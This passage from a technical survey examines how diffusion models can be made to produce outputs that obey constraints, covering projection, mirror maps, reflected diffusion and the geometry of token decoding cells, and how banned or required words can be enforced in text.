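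The proof has a second gap. It compares the two steps without noise and then adds noise by taking expectations, but a state with a smaller error before noise can have a larger expected error after it. For example, a state inside the narrow tip of a long triangle has no error, but random noise will usually move it outside, while a state just outside the triangle's long side has about an even chance of landing inside.

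According to the first corollary, the error after a step from the projected state eventually becomes as small as desired, but this can fail because the score can grow as fast as the step size shrinks. The corollary relies on the step size shrinking to zero, so that a state that starts in the feasible set can't move far out of it. Suppose all the training data equal 1 but the rule permits only numbers up to 0. Late in sampling, the score at 0 is about $1/\sigma_t^2$. Multiplied by the step size $\sigma_t^2/(2\sigma_T^2)$, it moves the state about $1/(2\sigma_T^2)$ out of the feasible set, however small $\sigma_t$ becomes. The final projection still moves the state back, but the size of that correction doesn't shrink to zero.

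In practice the method doesn't seem to depend on this corollary. Christopher and colleagues also tested a version whose step size doesn't shrink steadily. They note that the corollary doesn't apply to this version, but report that it did slightly better than the main one on the gravity videos.

The second corollary guarantees feasibility for convex sets, whatever the density. This is correct but narrower than necessary, since an exact final projection guarantees feasibility for any non-empty closed set. The paper lists its porosity experiment among the corollary's uses, although the porosity set isn't convex.

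The paper also presents these results as steps towards showing that samples converge to the most probable feasible point. Such convergence would be a serious fault in text generation, because the sampler would produce the same text every time.

### Path planning and protein design

Two experiments show that projection can behave very differently on different non-convex sets. In the 2024 path-planning experiment, a diffusion model generated a series of points in a plane, joined by straight lines, that had to lead from a start to a goal without hitting any obstacle. The set of valid paths is non-convex, because the average of a path that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right can run straight through it. Some obstacles were new, so some of the training paths ran through them. The projection represented each obstacle as a circle, or as several circles if it had another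 shape, and required every line segment to stay at least a radius away from each circle's centre. It was computed with an interior-point solver, a general-purpose optimiser that finds only local solutions to such problems.

Projected Diffusion Models found a valid path in 100% of single attempts on both maps, compared with 77.1% and 53.3% for the conditional model. Running an optimiser on the conditional model's finished paths left its success rates unchanged. A final projection therefore guarantees feasibility only if the solver succeeds, and here it often failed. Projection during sampling took 383 seconds per path, while the conditional model took 0.56.

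The 2025 protein experiment used the box with a cone-shaped forbidden region. When Christopher and colleagues applied the 2024 method with only this rule, every output was feasible but none was a realistic protein. Many atoms piled up on the edges of the box and the surface of the cone. When they added the local rules of protein structure to the projection, such as bond lengths and angles, the solver never converged for any sample at any time step.

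The two papers don't isolate the cause of this difference. Christopher and colleagues blame the combination of many dimensions, complex non-convex constraints and very noisy states, which can trap a solver in local minima. A path has relatively few coordinates, and each obstacle rule involves only one segment, so moving a few points often repairs the path. The solver could also start from its previous solution. In a protein, moving one atom to correct a bond can break the next bond or push an atom into the cone.

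Exact equations are probably not the whole explanation. Fixing a bond's length is a non-convex constraint because it confines one atom to the surface of a sphere around the other. But the human-motion experiment also fixed limb lengths, and its projection worked.

The newer method, which corrects the clean estimate, succeeded on the box-and-cone test. Its settings for this test give the constraint an infinite weight at both the first and last steps, so gentler early corrections don't explain the improvement. Projecting the clean estimate probably helped, but it wasn't the only change. The new projection had an explicit formula for the box and cone and moved whole folded segments as rigid pieces while the links between them adjusted, so the method avoided the combined projection on which the earlier solver had failed. The sampler also used guidance.

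More rounds of projection can make the samples worse. For the task with exact bonds, the newer method alternates between repairing the local structure and repairing the bonds to the other molecule. On one test protein, one round of repairs per diffusion step gave 80% usable structures, while three rounds gave 40.7%. The extra rounds left the local chemistry intact, but the protein chain was less likely to fold into the sheet needed for binding. Christopher and colleagues attribute this to the repairs outweighing the diffusion model's updates.

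## Can mirror maps keep text samples inside the permitted set?

Projection moves a sample back whenever it leaves the feasible set. A mirror map makes this correction unnecessary by changing the coordinates so that the set's boundary is infinitely far away. A sampler that works in the new coordinates can never cross the boundary.

### How a mirror map works

A mirror map is the gradient of a strongly convex function on the feasible set. In one dimension, the gradient is the slope, and strongly convex means the slope rises everywhere at least at some fixed positive rate. No two points have the same slope, so the map has an inverse. The slope must also go to minus infinity at one edge of the set and plus infinity at the other, so that it takes every real value.

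For the numbers between 0 and 1, one suitable function is $x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)$. The map is its slope, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. It sends 0.5 to 0, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.9999 to 9.2, and no finite number corresponds to 1.

For text, the relevant set is the probability simplex, which contains every probability distribution over the vocabulary. If the $V$ tokens have probabilities $x_1, \dots, x_V$, the entropic mirror map is the gradient of $\sum_i x_i \log x_i$. The last probability is whatever the others leave over, so $V-1$ coordinates are enough. The map and its inverse are

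$$y_i = \log\frac{x_i}{x_V}, \qquad x_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{1+\sum_{j<V} e^{y_j}}.$$

The inverse is the softmax function, which language models already use to turn scores into probabilities, with the last token's score fixed at zero.

Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "fish", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new coordinates are $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ and $\log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$. To recover the probabilities, we take the exponentials, 2.5 and 1.5, add a 1 for "fish", and divide all three by their sum, 5. This gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

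If noise then changes the coordinates by −2 and +3, the inverse map gives probabilities of 0.011, 0.957 and 0.032, which is a very different distribution but still valid. Adding the same noise directly to the probabilities would give "cat" a probability of −1.5.

### Diffusion in the new coordinates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a generative model on this idea in *Mirror Diffusion Models for Constrained and Watermarked Generation*. They map every training example to the new coordinates and train an ordinary diffusion model there. To generate a sample, they run the model and apply the inverse map once at the end. The inverse map sends every point into the feasible set, so even an untrained network would produce feasible outputs.

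Tests of the mirror model used synthetic data in balls and simplices with 2 to 20 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, 19% of a standard diffusion model's samples fell outside the ball and 69% fell outside the simplex, while none of the mirror model's did. The mirror model matched the data distribution more closely than the standard model in six of the ten tests and less closely in the other four. Enforcing the constraint therefore did not consistently reduce sample quality, though a simplex over a real vocabulary has thousands of times more dimensions than these.

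A second experiment used constraints as invisible watermarks in images. The owner secretly chooses a set of directions in pixel space and a permitted range along each. An image carries the watermark if it falls within every range. The mirror model did worse than a single projection at the end of sampling. With the tightest ranges, its FID on pictures of faces was 15.7, compared with 3.1 for projection. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because they had to project the training images into the permitted set first, which shifted the distribution of the training data. The final projection probably did little damage because random directions in pixel space have little to do with what an image shows.

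The watermark experiment also shows that each new constraint needs a new mirror map, training data inside the new set and a newly trained model, whereas projection can add a constraint to an existing model. Retraining would be impractical for a user who wants to ban a different word in each request. However, the simplex is the same for all text, so a model needs to learn it only once.

### Mirror maps for sequences of tokens

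A text of $L$ tokens needs one distribution per position, so it corresponds to a point in a product of $L$ simplices. Tae (2023) applied the entropic map to each position separately in *Mirror Diffusion Models*, a theoretical report without experiments.

This map gives infinite values for a known token, which sits at a corner of the simplex because its probability is 1 and every other token's is 0. In Tae's version, which keeps all $V$ coordinates, 1 maps to 1 and every 0 maps to minus infinity. An earlier text model, SSD-LM, avoided infinities by giving the correct token a score of $k$ and every other token $-k$, then applying softmax at the end. Tae showed that this method is close to a mirror diffusion model with the entropic map.

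The finite scores place each token inside the simplex, sometimes far from its corner. With $k = 5$ and three tokens, softmax gives the correct token a probability of 99.99%. With 32,000 tokens, the same scores give it only 41%, because the tiny probabilities of the others add up. It is still by far the most probable token, so picking the token with the highest probability recovers it.

Tae also argued that SSD-LM lacks a correction term. In mirror Langevin sampling, on which Tae's model is based, the noise on a token's coordinate grows as the token's probability falls, so a token 100 times less probable gets noise 10 times larger. Liu and colleagues don't need this correction because they define a standard diffusion process in the new coordinates from the start.

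*TESS 2* (Tae, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses the $\pm k$ scores, with $k = 5$, in a text model adapted from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. At each step, the network predicts token scores for every position. The sampler picks the highest-scoring token at each position, resets its score to $k$ and the rest to $-k$, and adds slightly less noise than before. This is much like the clamping in Diffusion-LM. The sampler can also add the gradient of a reward model to steer the text towards what users prefer, but this guidance doesn't enforce a constraint. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) uses the same $\pm k$ representation.

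A model can also stay on the simplex without changing coordinates. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) uses noise that is itself a probability distribution. In the simplest version of its sampler, each step draws a token from the network's prediction and mixes it with the current state. For example, if the state is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the drawn token is "dog" (the second entry) and the state keeps a weight of 0.6, the next state is (0.3, 0.58, 0.12). The simplex is convex, so every such mixture is valid.

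Two more papers use the entropic map, but for purposes other than enforcing a rule about strings. *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it in training, to change a model's token probabilities while keeping them valid. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) uses it when projecting image latents, where the solver must find mixing weights that sum to one.

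### Reflection at the boundary

Reflected diffusion keeps the original coordinates and bounces the path off the boundary. If a number must stay between 0 and 1 and a step would take it from 0.9 to 1.2, reflection puts it at 0.8, while projection puts it at 1, on the boundary.

*Reflected Diffusion Models* (Lou and Ermon, 2023) reflects the noise during both training and sampling. Many image models instead clip pixel values to the legal range after each sampling step, although their networks learned from unclipped noise. Lou and Ermon proved that clipping and reflection approach the same reflected process as the steps get smaller, but the networks in models that clip were not trained for that process. Clipping still helps. When Lou and Ermon ran a guided image model without it, about half of the samples came out blank.

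On the small images of CIFAR-10, the model in "Reflected Diffusion Models" had a worse FID (2.72) than the best competing model in the paper's comparison (1.97). The paper attributes the gap to faint noise left in the images. It also describes a model trained on a simplex with 1,000 categories, using the output probabilities of an image classifier as data. For this experiment, the paper reports only that training was stable. It includes no tests on text.

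Mirror diffusion is simpler to train because its noise has a standard formula. Liu and colleagues found that their model took 8% longer to run than a standard diffusion model, while a reflected model took more than 12 times as long. That reflected model has to check for the boundary at every step of the noise. Lou and Ermon's reflected model, which Liu and colleagues didn't time, approximates the noise efficiently on cubes and simplices, and Lou and Ermon report training times close to those of ordinary diffusion.

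Reflection can handle some non-convex sets. Lou and Ermon assume that the set is connected, closed and bounded, with a non-empty interior and a sufficiently regular boundary. A ring meets these conditions even though it isn't convex, but a collection of separate points fails them because it has no interior and isn't connected.

### A valid distribution is not a permitted string

Staying in the simplex guarantees that the numbers at each position form a probability distribution, but not that the decoded string obeys a rule. In the earlier example, where "()" and "ab" were the only permitted strings, the prediction at each position was a valid distribution, but half the outputs broke the rule.

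The same gap appears in practice with Sudoku. Every state in Deschenaux and colleagues' model consists of valid distributions over digits, yet the basic version solved only 88.4% of puzzles. Giving the network its previous prediction as an extra input raised this to 99.1%. The states were on the simplex in both versions, so the improvement came from better predictions.

A product of simplices can enforce a rule that gives each position its own list of allowed tokens. The model leaves out the other tokens, so each position gets a smaller simplex with its own entropic map. A ban on a single token is one such rule. The telephone pattern is another if every token is one character, since positions 1 to 3 and 5 to 8 allow only digits and position 4 allows only a hyphen. If the vocabulary also contains "01" as one token, the lists no longer work, because what a position may hold depends on how many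 characters came before it.

Such lists can express a rule exactly if and only if swapping the tokens at one position between any two permitted texts of the same length always gives permitted texts. Swapping the second tokens of "()" and "ab" gives "(b" and "a)", so lists can't exactly express the rule that parentheses must balance. The model could still avoid breaking the rule by allowing only "(" at the first position and ")" at the second, but then it could never produce "ab".

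Adding convex constraints that link positions doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose a three-token text must contain "refund", and the only other token is "ok". "Refund" may come first, second or third, so the feasible set must contain a point for each of those texts. If the set is convex, it also contains their average, which gives "refund" a probability of one third at every position. Choosing the most probable token at each position then produces "ok ok ok", which doesn't contain "refund".

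### Why exact mirror maps need convex sets

A convex function has to be defined on a convex set, because the definition compares the function's value halfway between two points with the average of its values at those points, so the halfway point must be in the set too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method to convex constraints.

A different kind of map wouldn't help if each permitted text is a separate point. The new coordinates form one connected space, and a continuous map can't send a connected space onto separate points. Suppose one input maps to "()" and another to "ab". As the input moves gradually from the first to the second, so must the output, which therefore passes through points that represent neither text.

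Mirror maps can cause problems even on convex sets. Guan, Balasubramanian and Ma (2025), in *Mirror Flow Matching with Heavy-Tailed Priors for Generative Modeling on Convex Domains*, note that some common mirror maps send points near the boundary so far away that the transformed data have no finite variance. For example, a map that sends $x$ to $-1/x$ near zero turns 0.001 into −1,000. They use a gentler map and start sampling from noise that produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. The problem is worse for text because known tokens lie exactly at the corners of the simplex.

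### Learned mirror maps

Feng, Baptista and Bouman (2024), in *Neural Approximate Mirror Maps for Constrained Diffusion Models*, replace the exact map with two neural networks. One maps images to the new coordinates, and the other maps them back. Training penalises three things:

- Round-trip error: mapping a point there and back should return the same point.
- Constraint violation: after the first network maps an image and noise disturbs the result, the second should still return a point close to the feasible set.
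- Unnecessary change: the first network should alter images as little as possible.

A diffusion model then learns in the new coordinates, and the second network maps its samples back. An optional last stage trains the second network further on the diffusion model's samples.

The method requires a differentiable measure of distance to the feasible set, but not convexity. Feng and colleagues tested it on five kinds of images and compared the average violation with that of an ordinary diffusion model:

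| Constraint | Reduction in average violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed total brightness | 78% |
| Burgers' equation for a fluid | 91% |
| Fluid flow without compression | 77% |
| Repeating tiles | 96% |
| Exactly eight galaxies | 38% |

Only two of the five constraints, Burgers' equation and the galaxy count, are non-convex. Linear equations describe the other three, so their permitted sets are convex. The galaxy count is the closest to a rule about text, because it concerns whole objects, and it improved least. Before the optional last stage, the learned map's average violation of the galaxy count was higher than the ordinary model's. The effect on image quality is unclear, because one measure of distance from the real data favoured the ordinary model in all five tests, while another favoured the learned map in four.

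These reductions in violation don't guarantee that every sample is permitted. The second network learns to return points near the feasible set for the inputs it is likely to receive, but nothing forces its output into the set. When the permitted texts are separate points, more training can't fully remove this weakness. Neural networks of this kind are continuous, so if the second network can produce two different permitted texts, it must map some inputs to points between them, outside the set.

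Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, use neither a mirror map nor a distance. Their training method needs only a yes-or-no check of each sample, which a parser could provide for text. The user chooses a target success rate below 100%. In the ideal solution, permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities. If 60% of the training data obey the rule and the target is 99%, each permitted output becomes 1.65 times as likely, and each forbidden one becomes one fortieth as likely. They prove that the success rate comes close to the target if the network is accurate enough. They tested the method on chaotic physical systems and molecules, not on text, and even a perfect model with a 99% target would break the rule in 1% of outputs.

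## What shape is the set of vectors that decode to permitted text?

For text, the feasible set contains every list of vectors that decodes to permitted text, and its shape depends on both the rule and the decoder. With the simplest decoders, it is a union of convex polyhedra, one for each permitted text, and this union is usually not convex.

### The cell of a single token

A token's decoding cell is the region of vector space that decodes to that token. Suppose the decoder picks the nearest embedding. It then picks token $v$, with embedding $e_v$, if for every other token $u$

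$$\|x - e_v\|^2 \le \|x - e_u\|^2.$$

Expanding the squares gives $\|x\|^2$ on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

$$2(e_u - e_v)\cdot x \le \|e_u\|^2 - \|e_v\|^2.$$

This inequality is linear in $x$, so it describes a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two embeddings. The cell is the overlap of the half-spaces for all the other tokens. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any overlap of convex sets, so the cell is a convex, possibly unbounded polyhedron, also called a Voronoi cell.

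A linear decoder instead gives each token a score $w_v \cdot x + b_v$ and picks the highest. Token $v$ has the highest score if

$$(w_u - w_v)\cdot x + (b_u - b_v) < 0$$

for every other token $u$. As Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, point out, each of these conditions is again a half-space. The nearest-embedding decoder is the special case with $w_v = e_v$ and $b_v = -\tfrac12\|e_v\|^2$.

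The offsets $b_v$ control the sizes of the cells. If token a has the embedding 0 and token b has 1, the nearest-embedding decoder switches from a to b at 0.5. Without offsets, the scores are 0 and $x$, so the switch moves to 0, which is a's embedding. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) adjusts the offsets until the cell sizes match the tokens' probabilities, raising them for tokens whose cells are too small and lowering them for those whose cells are too large.

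The cells of a nearest-embedding decoder are convex under Euclidean distance but not necessarily under other distances, as *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) notes. Manhattan distance, for example, adds up the horizontal and vertical differences. Under this distance, (1.4, 0) and (0.4, 2) are both closer to (0, 0) than to (2, 1), but their midpoint, (0.9, 1), is closer to (2, 1).

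### From tokens to texts

Suppose the decoder handles each position separately. A list of $n$ vectors then decodes to the text $w_1 \dots w_n$ exactly when each vector lies in the cell of its token. The text's cell is the product of its tokens' cells, which is another convex polyhedron. If $L$ is the set of permitted texts and $C_v$ is the cell of token $v$, the feasible set is

$$F = \bigcup_{w \in L} C_{w_1} \times C_{w_2} \times \dots \times C_{w_n}.$$

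The same text can have several cells, because "cat" can be split into the tokens "ca" and "t" or "c" and "at". The union has to include them all.

The smallest interesting example has two tokens, a = 0 and b = 1, and a rule that permits only the texts "ab" and "ba". In the plane, "ab" is the point (0, 1), and its cell is the quadrant above and to the left of (0.5, 0.5). "ba" is the point (1, 0), and its cell is the opposite quadrant. The two cells meet only at (0.5, 0.5), and the other two quadrants decode to "aa" and "bb".

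This feasible set isn't convex. The point (0.2, 0.6) decodes to "ab" and (0.6, 0.2) decodes to "ba", but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), decodes to "aa", which isn't permitted. Replacing the set with the smallest convex set that contains it doesn't help, because that is the whole plane, so every string would be permitted.

Some rules produce a convex union. If a text must end in b, the cells of "ab" and "bb" together form the half-plane above 0.5. But banning even a single token can break convexity. If a third token, c, has the embedding 2, banning b leaves the numbers below 0.5 and above 1.5, with a gap in between.

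### Embeddings or cells?

A sampler can project onto the exact embeddings of the permitted texts, which are isolated points, or onto their whole cells. The results are quite different:

| Input | Nearest permitted embeddings | Nearest point in a permitted cell |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.45) | (0, 1), "ab" | (0.4, 0.5), edge of "ab" |
| (0.45, 0.4) | (1, 0), "ba" | (0.5, 0.4), edge of "ba" |
| Distance between the two results | 1.41 | 0.14 |

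The two inputs are only 0.07 apart, but projection onto exact embeddings sends them to points 1.41 apart. The input (0.4, 0.45) is 0.68 from "ab" and 0.75 from "ba", so it goes to "ab". The other input has the same coordinates swapped, so it goes to "ba". Projection onto cells moves each point only as far as the nearest boundary, so the results stay closer together. This projection is still discontinuous, because two inputs on opposite sides of the diagonal always go to different cells, however close together they are.

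Projecting onto the permitted embeddings and projecting onto their cells can also give different texts. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings 0, 1 and 10, and the rule bans the middle one. The nearest permitted embedding to 4 is 0. But the cell of the token at 0 ends at 0.5 and the cell of the token at 10 begins at 5.5, so the nearest permitted cell to 4 belongs to the token at 10.

Projecting onto a cell puts the result on the cell's boundary. At (0.4, 0.5) the second number is equally close to a and b, so the decoder may still output "aa". Requiring a minimum margin between the highest score and the second highest fixes this. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same margin to identify hidden states that the vocabulary can't express with confidence. A required margin of 0.01 moves the result to (0.4, 0.51). Each boundary shifts inwards but stays flat,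 so the smaller cells are still convex polyhedra.

A larger margin may be wise late in sampling, when the denoiser becomes very sensitive near boundaries. The exact denoiser's clean estimate changes with the noisy state at a rate of $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ times the remaining variance of the embedding. Halfway between a and b that variance is 0.25, so at $\sigma_t = 0.05$ the rate is about 100. Moving the noisy state 0.01 toward b, in a step centered on the midpoint, raises the probability of b from 12% to 88%.

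Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* that this sensitivity grows without limit as the noise disappears, while training examples near the boundaries become rare. Yet a model's own samples pass near these boundaries. When Davis and colleagues added a second kind of corruption so that training covered such states, accuracy on TinyGSM, a test of school mathematics, rose from 4.42% to 16.00%. A projection that leaves vectors near cell boundaries would probably put the sampler in the same poorly trained region.

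Projecting onto exact embeddings avoids those states, but it forces the sampler to choose tokens before the estimates are reliable. For this reason, Li and colleagues suggested starting the clamping later, although they found that clamping at every step did little harm.

Exact embeddings also help only if they decode to the right text. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) explicitly requires that encoding a text and then decoding the result return the same text. Nearest-embedding decoders meet this requirement whenever all the embeddings are different, but linear decoders may not, even then. For example, suppose two tokens have the embeddings 1 and 2, and a linear decoder gives them the scores $x$ and $2x$ for an input vector $x$. The first token's embedding then produces scores of 1 and 2, so it decodes to the second token.

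### Tokens with empty cells

A linear decoder can leave a token without a cell. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2 and −1, so that their scores are $x$, $2x$ and $-x$. The second token outscores the first when $x$ is positive, and the third outscores it when $x$ is negative. The first token's score is therefore never strictly the highest.

In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general version for decoders without offsets. If a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of all the tokens' vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them, some token on the hull always has a higher score. In one small language model with 50-dimensional vectors, they compared the best-performing 500 words inside the hull with the best-performing 500 others. The highest probability each word ever received averaged 0.4% for the words inside the hull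 and 76.5% for the others. With 200 dimensions, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%. Their method for finding words inside the hull was approximate.

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact linear-programming test for whether a token's half-spaces share any point. They call a token "unargmaxable" if its half-spaces share no point. None of the seven language models they tested had such tokens, but 13 of 143 translation models did. Most of these tokens were rare fragments that a translation would hardly ever need.

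A small number of dimensions doesn't cause empty cells by itself. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for a model to rank the right token first if the vectors are suitably arranged. For example, if they all lie on a circle, every token has a cell, although the cells are very narrow when the vocabulary is large. With random vectors for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no empty cells above about 30 dimensions.

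Continuous text diffusion often uses few dimensions. Gulrajani and Hashimoto, for example, used 16 in their experiments with Plaid. Even then, a nearest-embedding decoder has no empty cells as long as no two tokens share an embedding, because every embedding is nearest to itself. With one-dimensional embeddings of −1, 1 and 2, the middle token's cell is the interval from 0 to 1.5.

A token's empty cell matters most when a rule requires that token. No vector decodes to a text containing the token, so there may be no feasible vectors even though the rule permits many texts.

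A cell can also exist but be too small to be useful. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) finds such regions in multi-label classifiers and notes that the corresponding label combinations are hard to predict in practice. The size of a cell determines how often random vectors land in it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this to define a probability distribution over prompts, by drawing Gaussian vectors, mapping them into embedding space and decoding each position to the nearest token.

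### Decoders that read the context

So far, each position's vector alone has determined its token. Several continuous models use decoders that also read the other positions, so their cells need not be polyhedra.

Plaid's basic decoder picks the nearest embedding, but the full model uses its denoising network to decode. The score of a token at one position has two parts: how close the vector is to the token's embedding, and how well the token fits the other positions. Suppose the context makes b four times as likely as a. With a noise level of $\sigma$, the boundary between a and b moves from 0.5 to

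$$0.5 - \sigma^2 \log 4.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the boundary is at 0.15, so even a vector at 0.2 decodes to b. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the boundary is at 0.49, because the vector is much stronger evidence than the context.

The context consists of other vectors that the sampler is also moving, so the boundary at position 1 depends on the vector at position 2 and vice versa. A text's cell is therefore not a product of separate cells, one per position, and its boundaries can curve. A fixed context would only change the offsets, and each cell would still be a polyhedron. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* steers Plaid towards the region that decodes to valid strings, but no short list of inequalities describes this region.

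ELF, from Hu and colleagues, has a similar difficulty. At the last step it runs the whole network once more, in a "decode" mode, and applies a linear decoder to the output. The cells are convex polyhedra in the space of network outputs, but the sampler controls the network's input. Because the network is nonlinear, the corresponding regions of input space can be curved or split into pieces.

Projecting onto exact embeddings is also harder in ELF. Its embeddings come from an encoder that processes the whole sentence, so the same token has different vectors in different sentences. To find the nearest permitted text, a sampler would have to encode every candidate text in full instead of looking up each token's embedding.

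CoDAR generates its final text from left to right, using all the vectors for each token. Shen and colleagues prove that decoding each position separately can never do better on average than decoding the whole sequence, and does worse when the tokens still depend on each other given the vectors. In the "ab"/"ba" example, the vectors at (0.5, 0.5) don't favour either text. If both texts are equally likely, decoding each position separately leaves one bit of uncertainty per position, or two bits in total. Decoding the whole sequence leaves only one bit, because the first token determines the second.

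CoDAR's decoder could also enforce a rule without projection, by checking each prefix as an ordinary left-to-right model does. This would guarantee valid text, but if the vectors encode invalid text, the decoder would have to write something different from what they encode.

### The same rule over whole strings

Whether the feasible set is convex depends on how we represent the output. Suppose we represent it as a probability distribution over the whole strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", instead of as two vectors. The rule then requires "aa" and "bb" to have probability zero. Any mixture of two distributions that satisfy this also satisfies it, so the feasible set is convex. The same argument works for any rule about which strings are valid, however complicated.

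The result of projection in this space depends on how distance is measured, even though the set is convex. Suppose the model gives the permitted strings "ab" and "ba" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the two forbidden strings 0.4 and 0.2. Euclidean projection adds 0.3 to each permitted string, giving 0.6 and 0.4. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the model's gives 0.75 and 0.25. This keeps the model's three-to-one ratio and is the same as conditioning the model's distribution on the string being permitted.

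For 64 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the space has about $10^{288}$ coordinates, too many for a model to output. Models therefore output a separate prediction for each position, which takes only 64 × 32,000 numbers, or about two million.

This reduction does not preserve convexity. An even mix of "ab" and "ba" is valid as a distribution over whole strings, but drawing each position independently from its per-position prediction gives "aa" or "bb" half the time, and both are invalid. The same problem arose with "()" and "ab" earlier.

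If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of b at the two positions, an independent draw is valid with probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q.$$

This probability equals one only at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the feasible set shrinks to those two points if the decoder samples tokens at random. Because a is embedded as 0 and b as 1, the pair $(p, q)$ is also the clean estimate in Plaid's sense, the average embedding at each position. At (0.4, 0.6), picking the most probable token at each position always gives "ab", which is valid, but sampling each position independently from the same prediction gives valid text only 52% of the time.

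The per-position predictions of all valid distributions form the straight segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0). When the decoder picks the most probable token at each position, every point on the segment except the midpoint decodes to a permitted text. This convex set therefore nearly works in this small example, but for the rule that a three-token text must contain "refund", the corresponding convex set includes a prediction that decodes to "ok ok ok".

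### Non-convex sets can be easy to search

Each cell is convex, so projecting onto one is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The union of cells isn't convex, but a sampler can project onto it by solving this problem for every permitted cell and keeping the result closest to the original vector.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) uses this approach to find the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction of a classifier based on the single nearest training example. The inputs with a different prediction form a union of cells, one for each training example with another label. The method solves one quadratic program per cell, so it runs in polynomial time. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) reaches a similar result for classifiers that compare inputs with prototypes. The problem is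 often non-convex, but it reduces to convex programs if the classifier uses Euclidean distance.

The equivalent problem for neural networks with the common ReLU activation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This suggests that exact projection will be hard with decoders that are themselves deep networks, such as those of Plaid and ELF.

With simple decoders, the obstacle for text is the number of cells. If every character is one token, the telephone pattern permits 10 million strings, so solving one program for each would be slow. But the squared distance to a text is a sum over positions, so the values at each position are enough to calculate it. For the point (0.4, 0.45), a adds 0.16 and b adds 0.36 at the first position, while a adds 0.2025 and b adds 0.3025 at the second. The squared distance is therefore 0.4625 to "ab" and 0.5625 to "ba".

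In the telephone pattern, the choice of digit at one position doesn't affect which digits are permitted at the others, so a program can choose the nearest digit at each of the seven digit positions separately. This takes 70 distance calculations instead of 10 million. When a rule does link positions, dynamic programming can still find the nearest permitted text without listing every permitted text, provided a finite automaton can check the rule.

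Other rules are hard to satisfy. If a rule permits only texts that spell out a solution to a large scheduling problem, finding any permitted text is as hard as solving that problem. The difficulty comes from the rule rather than from non-convexity, because the schedule is no easier to find when the same rule is expressed as a convex set of distributions over whole strings.

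## Can banned and required words be enforced by projection?

Some word rules apply to one token at a time, so a sampler can project each position separately. Projection gets harder when a required word may appear anywhere or when a word spans several tokens, because the positions then depend on each other.

### A required token at a fixed position

Suppose the fifth token must be "refund". If the decoder handles each position separately, the feasible set contains every sequence whose fifth vector lies in the cell of "refund". This set is convex. The sampler can project onto it by moving the fifth vector to the nearest point of the cell, or it can set the vector to the embedding of "refund". The second option is a kind of clamping in which the user, not the sampler, chooses the token.

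Clamping many positions at once gives infilling, where the user supplies part of the text and the model writes the rest. Continuous models usually paste the fixed tokens back in without noise after every sampling step, as Jung describes in *Noise Your Prompt* (2026). The code in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting* (2026) similarly restores the user's tokens before and after each step of a discrete model.

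Clamping guarantees that the fixed tokens appear, but not that the rest of the text fits them. Jung tested this on Sudoku, where the clues are the fixed tokens. A model trained the standard way, with noise-free clues, solved 68.5% of easy puzzles and only 3.7% of hard ones. Adding noise to the clues in most training examples raised the best results to 91.2% and 24.7%. The noise also made the solutions more varied. On a puzzle about placing queens on a 10 × 10 chessboard, 20 attempts found 73.8% of the valid solutions on average, up from 50.6%.

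Clamping may also fail on a model that wasn't trained for it. Jung trained one model on clues that were always as noisy as the rest of the grid, then pasted in clean clues during sampling. The model solved 1.4% of the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones. Adding the current level of noise to the pasted tokens should avoid this mismatch, but it would hide the required words from the network in the early steps.

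For ordinary text, the results are better. Li and colleagues gave Diffusion-LM the first and last sentences of a short story and had it write the middle one. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human-written answers, was 7.1, compared with 6.7 for a left-to-right model trained for the same task. Human judges found no significant difference between the two. Diffusion-LM generated several candidates for each story and kept the one most similar to the others, so these results don't measure the quality of a single sample.

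### A banned token

There are two ways to ban a token in a per-position prediction, and only one gives a convex set. The weaker rule, which requires only that the banned token not be the most probable one, gives a non-convex set. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and the first is banned, the predictions (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0.45, 0, 0.55) both obey the rule, but their midpoint, (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), breaks it.

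The stricter rule requires the banned token to have probability zero at every position. Any mixture of two predictions that meet this rule also meets it, so the set of allowed predictions is convex. The rule still allows every string without the banned token, because such a string already gives that token probability zero at every position.

Projection is simple under both rules. Suppose the prediction is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1):

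- Under the weaker rule, the nearest permitted prediction is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The sampler averages the probabilities of the banned token and its closest rival, then adds a small margin to break the tie.
- Under the stricter rule with Euclidean distance, the sampler divides the banned token's probability equally among the others, which gives (0, 0.65, 0.35).
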